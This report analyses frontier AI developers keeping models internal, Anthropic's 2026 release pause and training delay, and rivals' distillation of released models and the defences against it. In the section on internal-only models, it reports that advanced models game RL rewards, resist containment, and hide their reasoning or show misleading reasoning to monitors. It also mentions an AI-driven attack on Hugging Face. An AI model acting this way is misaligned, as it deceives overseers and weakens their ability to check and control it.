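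The unreleased models in METR's November assessment of Anthropic are the best-documented recent case of a developer keeping models internal, because outside researchers saw internal data on them. METR called them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and the Indian Express reports that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. METR also listed a model called Unreleased 2022, so the practice predates current worries about automated research.

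Outsiders can't tell what became of the three. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, four days after METR published, and either could be a version of one of the three. That month, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof shows that Anthropic had a very strong model inside, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the company was holding the model back because of safety or cost, or because it wasn't finished.

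### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced a pause on releases, a delay to training and a waiting period for research. In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down so safety work can keep up. The new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

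The pause on releases is the least clearly defined of the three measures. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says it covers the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says it covers some frontier models and lasts until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. The pause came three weeks after two releases, so it didn't stop them, and Anthropic decides when its systems are good enough.

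Anthropic also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller-scale research continues. Amodei says the delay is mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment, and that no incident prompted it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

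Some of the accompanying changes may matter more than the six weeks. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from its RL, pre-training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and it is now moving well over 100. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing environments that make its most sensitive weights harder to steal.

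The third measure is an experimental delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it as soon as the company approves it for internal use. METR's three models finished training roughly five or six weeks apart, so a 14-day wait after each one would have kept capability researchers on an older model for about a third of the time.

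#### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides what counts as capability work and what is exempt as safety work. The two are hard to separate, because a better way of grading answers could make a model both safer and more capable.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pre-training some models and might have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The dates of METR's three models make that possible. Another commenter replies that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower.

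The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 26, in which the company had already told investors that it was delaying pre-training of a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches, though sceptical, accepts that a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. But the filing doesn't show how much work the delay has displaced. Outside evaluators could use the cluster's job records to check that, and to see who ran a new model during its 14-day wait.

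The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the essay is weak evidence that investors like caution, though they clearly didn't panic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher, and some coverage treated the share price as investors' judgment of the pause. But the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, and investors could have read about the delay a month earlier.

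### How much a delay slows AI development

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes the figure from the group's forecasting model, which simulates how better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

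The number is this small mainly because research continues during the delay. Greenblatt's split between better methods and larger training runs allows a rough estimate. If a third of progress comes from larger runs, and that third stopped completely for 42 days, Anthropic would lose 14 days of progress. The loss should be smaller than that, because Anthropic can use the chips for experiments or for RL on existing models, and the January run can include whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. These would have to make up for about 80% of the loss to bring it down to two or three days, which is optimistic but not absurd.

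Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring the delay to the next release, while Lifland is measuring the delay to research. The next model may well reach customers six weeks late, which hurts a company whose rival is two months behind, but the research programme can still reach a given level of capability only a few days late. The research delay matters more for safety, unless the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal or its next model much better aligned.

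The same group expects far more from waiting periods:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for US law | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

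A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with every new model, while the training delay happens once. The last row assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid some of the wait by improving its model in many small steps. All of these figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on the model's assumptions about how much AI accelerates research. If the acceleration is weaker, denying researchers the newest AI model for two weeks will slow them less.

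Lifland welcomes the 14-day experiment, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is longer than the US lead over China, so he wants an early pause and an attempt at an international agreement. Amodei's essay suggests that a domestic slowdown with the right precautions could be enough, but a six-week delay can't test either view.

### The argument over keeping models inside for good

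*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, says that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that are far more powerful than the public ones and that were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

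The sources worry partly that more capable models get better at earning RL rewards by cheating. They also say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors, which would weaken one of the main ways companies check their agents. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has counted how many employees agree with them, but the July incidents make their account credible.

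OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost.

#### What internal-only use prevents

The clearest benefit of keeping a model inside the company is that it denies access to criminals who would misuse it. If one customer in a million would attempt a serious attack, releasing the model to 50 million people gives access to about 50 would-be attackers. A company with 5,000 staff would probably have none, and could monitor them much more closely than its customers. Filters on a released model help, but attackers can keep trying to get past them, and the company can't take back what attackers have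 already learned.

Keeping a model inside also stops rivals from training their own models on its outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that longer release delays would therefore probably preserve the US lead over China and might widen it.

The public could still get some benefit from a model that is kept inside. Axios describes one idea, in which AI companies would keep the model and sell products built on it for business, science or mathematics. A drug company might submit a research problem and receive a checked result, without being able to ask the model anything else. That would block many kinds of misuse, but the AI company would have to build and check a separate product for each use, and many small customers would get nothing.

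#### What it leaves in place

None of this protects anyone from the company's own agents. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Keeping a model inside doesn't slow the research either. ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as slowing AI development, because companies keep building. Chips freed from serving customers could even speed up research a little. Serving customers took at most 34% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. If the company served nobody, its other work would have about 50% more chips, but it would have no revenue to pay for them. By Greenblatt's rule, research on methods would then go about 20% faster. Moving only a small part of the customers' chips to research would make very little difference, so internal-only use mainly preserves the speedup that staff already get from the model.

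Keeping the best models internal is hard to sustain financially. A company can support itself by selling its older models while they are still the best on the market, but GLM-5.3 shows how quickly other developers can match them in at least one skill. Once a rival releases something better, customers leave, and the company has to release its own model or shrink. Internal-only use is therefore much more stable if all the leading developers agree to it or a law requires it.

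The strongest objection to keeping a model internal is that outsiders would know less about it. Thousands of independent people test a released model and report what it gets wrong, but for an internal model the public depends on the company and the evaluators it lets in. METR, for example, needed Anthropic's invitation and had to accept its redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies still decide what access evaluators get, even though Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the developers have fallen short of that promise, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

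A government that saw only Anthropic's released models could mistake the company's acceleration for a single jump and easily conclude that it had more time than it does. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also have no chance to prepare for a skill they had never seen in use.

Amodei's proposed law would cover part of this gap by requiring a risk assessment whenever a developer starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also let the government block internal training or use, as well as a release. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over how to use it, because nobody can yet measure these risks precisely. He would rather limit how much compute companies may use for AI research, since regulators could measure compute more easily than safety.

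### Matching the choice to the danger

Much of the disagreement about when to release a model comes from treating misuse and loss of control as one problem. Keeping a model inside the company works well against misuse but poorly against loss of control, so the company should test for each risk separately before deciding.

| What the tests find | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The model behaves well and adds little to what attackers can do | General release |
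| It behaves well but could help attackers | Defenders first, then general release once safeguards pass a test set in advance |
| It is safe to release but too expensive for most customers | A student for general use, with the large model's scores published |
| Staff can't reliably control it | No release and no ordinary internal work; safety research only, in a closed environment |
| The tests can't settle whether staff can control it | The same restrictions, until an outside evaluator agrees to lift them |

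Before training ends, the company should write down what results would justify releasing the model and what results would justify keeping it inside, because commercial pressure will be greatest once the model works. It should also set a date for reviewing any model it holds back, or a temporary hold could last for years without anyone deciding that it should.

Keeping a model's existence secret is much harder to justify than not releasing it. A company can publish an internal model's benchmark scores, main risks and the kinds of work it does without giving outsiders access. Competitors would learn something from this information, but far less than from the training methods that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The company should publish it when staff start using the model.

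## Limiting what rivals can learn from a released model

Anyone who can query a released model can save its answers and train another model on them. A company that trains other models on its strongest model's answers therefore has to expect rivals to do the same, with or without permission.

### What an outsider can copy

The owner of a model can use every distillation method described earlier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, explains in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that outsiders usually get only text. Without the model's probabilities or parameters, a rival can't use soft targets, have the teacher score each token of the student's writing, or prune the teacher into a smaller model.

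A rival can still collect a released model's answers to train on, and can have the model write practice tasks and grade a student model's attempts. The released model's reasoning is the most valuable text. Lambert thinks the answers would be very hard to train on without it. Leading developers now show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

A rival can also use a released model for its own research. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its RL environments and its infrastructure for building models. Hiding the model's reasoning does not prevent this, because the rival wants the finished code.

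Distillation is much less likely to transfer a model's safety training than its abilities. The Forum warns that a distilled model can have strong coding abilities but little of its teacher's safety training, which fits the experiments described earlier.

### The accusations

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In a letter of February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work (quoted in Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). DeepSeek hadn't commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). However, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues,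 2026) cites a 2025 rebuttal of the original accusation.

Anthropic has published the most detail, accusing three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and seven in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The numbers below are counts of exchanges with Claude.

| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
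| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; allegedly ran a resale service to collect exchanges |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count; allegedly bought transcripts from resellers |

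Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers. Lawfare reports that the letter described 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5.

Anthropic based its February accusations on matches in network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could inspect it, but Anthropic published only descriptions. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

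The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a rival learned. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed on its answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. A single agent task can also take dozens of exchanges. Alibaba's exchanges outnumber the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune its small models by almost 190 to 1, but they probably contain far fewer than 190 times as many useful examples.

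The US government made similar accusations on September 8 in an NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names six companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

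At least one claim in the advisory can't be right as written. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Either way, the list doesn't show how much each distilled model contributed to the training.

Some outside evidence points to copying. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were among the open models that most readily continued in the reasoning style of Claude and GPT. It found no evidence that they had memorised the reasoning word for word. Models could also pick up this style from AI-written text on the public web, so the finding supports the accusations but doesn't prove them.

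### How much the copying helps

Lambert argues that distillation is most useful near the start of post-training, when a developer fine-tunes a model on reasoning text to give RL something to build on. It probably helps most in a subject where the developer's models are weak, such as advanced physics. After that, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and run a lot of RL before the model comes close to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

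The copied text may still add a lot to the finished model. Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on mathematics and found that distillation followed by RL beat either method alone. Anthropic also reports significant gains in its own tests from fewer exchanges than these rivals collected, but it gives no figures.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation might let a developer approach the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Its evidence is limited. For instance, the open model Olmo 3 beat similar models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so a saving of that size would narrow the gap without closing it. If compute triples every year, as Kwa estimates,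 a threefold saving equals one year of growth and a tenfold gap equals about 25 months.

Ideas also spread in ways that limits on a model's answers can't prevent. Researchers gossip and change employers, and rivals learn from public announcements what is possible. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information. Epoch AI doubts that this kind of copying can make up for a tenfold compute gap either, partly because the leading companies also learn from their smaller rivals. But because rivals can copy ideas this way, fast progress alone is weak evidence of distillation.

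#### The dispute over Kimi K3

The clearest disagreement about a particular model is over Kimi K3. The US agencies say Moonshot trained it on significant data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have had any effect.

The release dates support Lambert's view. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, and Anthropic had made its Mythos-class models generally available only in June. The US government also temporarily imposed export controls on Fable, Fortune (2026) reports. Moonshot therefore had a few weeks at most. That is too short to have shaped pre-training, but possibly long enough for a late round of fine-tuning. Anthropic's September report also fits this view. Only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu.

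In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi says he thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly helped K3 but doesn't come close to fully explaining its capabilities. He notes that K3's unofficial ECI score is on the existing trend for Chinese models, which suggests Fable gave K3 no unusual boost. The score is weaker evidence about the effect of distillation in general, because earlier models on the trend may have learned from American ones too.

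OpenAI has also accused Moonshot, and Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* links that accusation to K3. OpenAI says a campaign to extract hidden reasoning began on July 1 and peaked at up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. It believes only a core group of those users was associated with Moonshot. K3 had been out for more than a week by the peak, so most of the extracted reasoning could only have helped a later model.

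### Defences and what they cost honest users

Showing a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning gives a rival less to train on, but it also makes it harder for an honest user to find where an answer went wrong. Javaheri and colleagues found that once a rival's model has also had RL, training on summaries and final answers helps it almost as much as training on the full reasoning. A developer could leave out more, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps that a rival would train on.

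**Contract terms.** Most leading developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, though this mainly restrains people who honor contracts. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) limited its distillation experiments to open models because of these terms, so it could not test the most widely used commercial models. *TraceForge* (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the teacher because that model's terms allow distillation. If Anthropic is right that earlier Qwen models learned from Claude, the TraceForge student model may have learned from Claude indirectly.

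The law on distillation is less clear than the contracts. Gizmodo's *What Is AI Model Distillation?* notes that Anthropic called Alibaba's conduct illicit, not illegal. According to bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert objects to the term "distillation attack" because it confuses a standard training method with fraud and other abuses of access.

The agencies advise developers to look for accounts that run around the clock, reach their usage limits at once or behave alike. A university's accounts might do all three when running a large benchmark. Suppose 5,000 of a developer's million accounts are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of those and flags 0.5% of the honest ones would flag 4,500 fraudulent accounts and 4,975 honest ones.

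Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory's recommendations include sending flagged accounts to a weaker model without telling the users. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then pay for worse answers, and an honest researcher might publish results for the wrong model. Asking for proof of identity is better because an honest user can clear up the mistake. Neither approach stops rivals from buying conversation logs from legitimate accounts, a problem described in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

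A rival blocked by one developer can move to another, so developers benefit from warning each other. The Slop News reports that OpenAI has confirmed it shares information through the Frontier Model Forum, and that companies are unsure how much antitrust rules let them share. Sharing technical signs of abuse does little harm to honest users, unless one developer's mistake gets them blocked everywhere.

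**Antidistillation sampling.** Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed changing the model's choice of words so that its reasoning makes bad training data. The developer keeps a small stand-in for the unknown student, plus a copy whose parameters it has moved slightly in the direction that makes the stand-in worse at, say, mathematics. At each step, the teacher picks the next token with these weights:

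weight = (teacher's probability)^(1/T) × exp(λ × Δ)

Δ = [log(damaged copy's probability) − log(stand-in's probability)] / ε

T is the temperature, ε is the size of the change to the copy, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Tokens that the damaged copy favours get a higher weight, because training on them pushes a student in the same harmful direction. At T = 1, if the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and λ × Δ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second, the second token's probability rises to 57%.

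In one test, students trained on this text performed worse than before training, while the teacher still solved 70% of the problems. Adding ordinary randomness had the same effect on students only when it lowered the teacher's accuracy to 20%. But a company would struggle to sell a model with deliberately worse answers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also notes that accuracy alone doesn't show whether the reasoning is still fluent and usable.

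The defence also looks much weaker if the rival goes on to train the student with reinforcement learning (RL). Javaheri and colleagues tested it at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After RL, students of the first two teachers performed almost as well as a student of the undefended teacher, and better than a model trained with RL alone. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, and it left the teacher nearly useless. The models were very small, so the result may not hold for large ones. Still, a developer should test any such defence on a student that has had RL, and have ordinary users compare the defended model with the original without knowing which is which.

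### Effects on releases

The threat of copying has changed how companies release models. Anthropic strengthened its distillation detectors when it launched Fable 5. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing the context that comes before Claude's reasoning, though some honest developers presumably want to do this.

There is much less evidence that concern about rivals learning from models has changed when companies release them. Epoch AI lists keeping the best models private as an option for leading developers, but Anthropic gave hacking as its reason for holding back its Mythos-class models for four months. Restricting access seems to have prevented direct copying, since Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

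Holding a model back may do little good if rivals can learn the same skills elsewhere. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards led Zhipu to give up on copying its hacking skills and turn to another American developer's top model before releasing GLM-5.3, which still came close to Mythos in those skills. A company considering a delay to prevent copying should first check what rivals can already learn from other public models.
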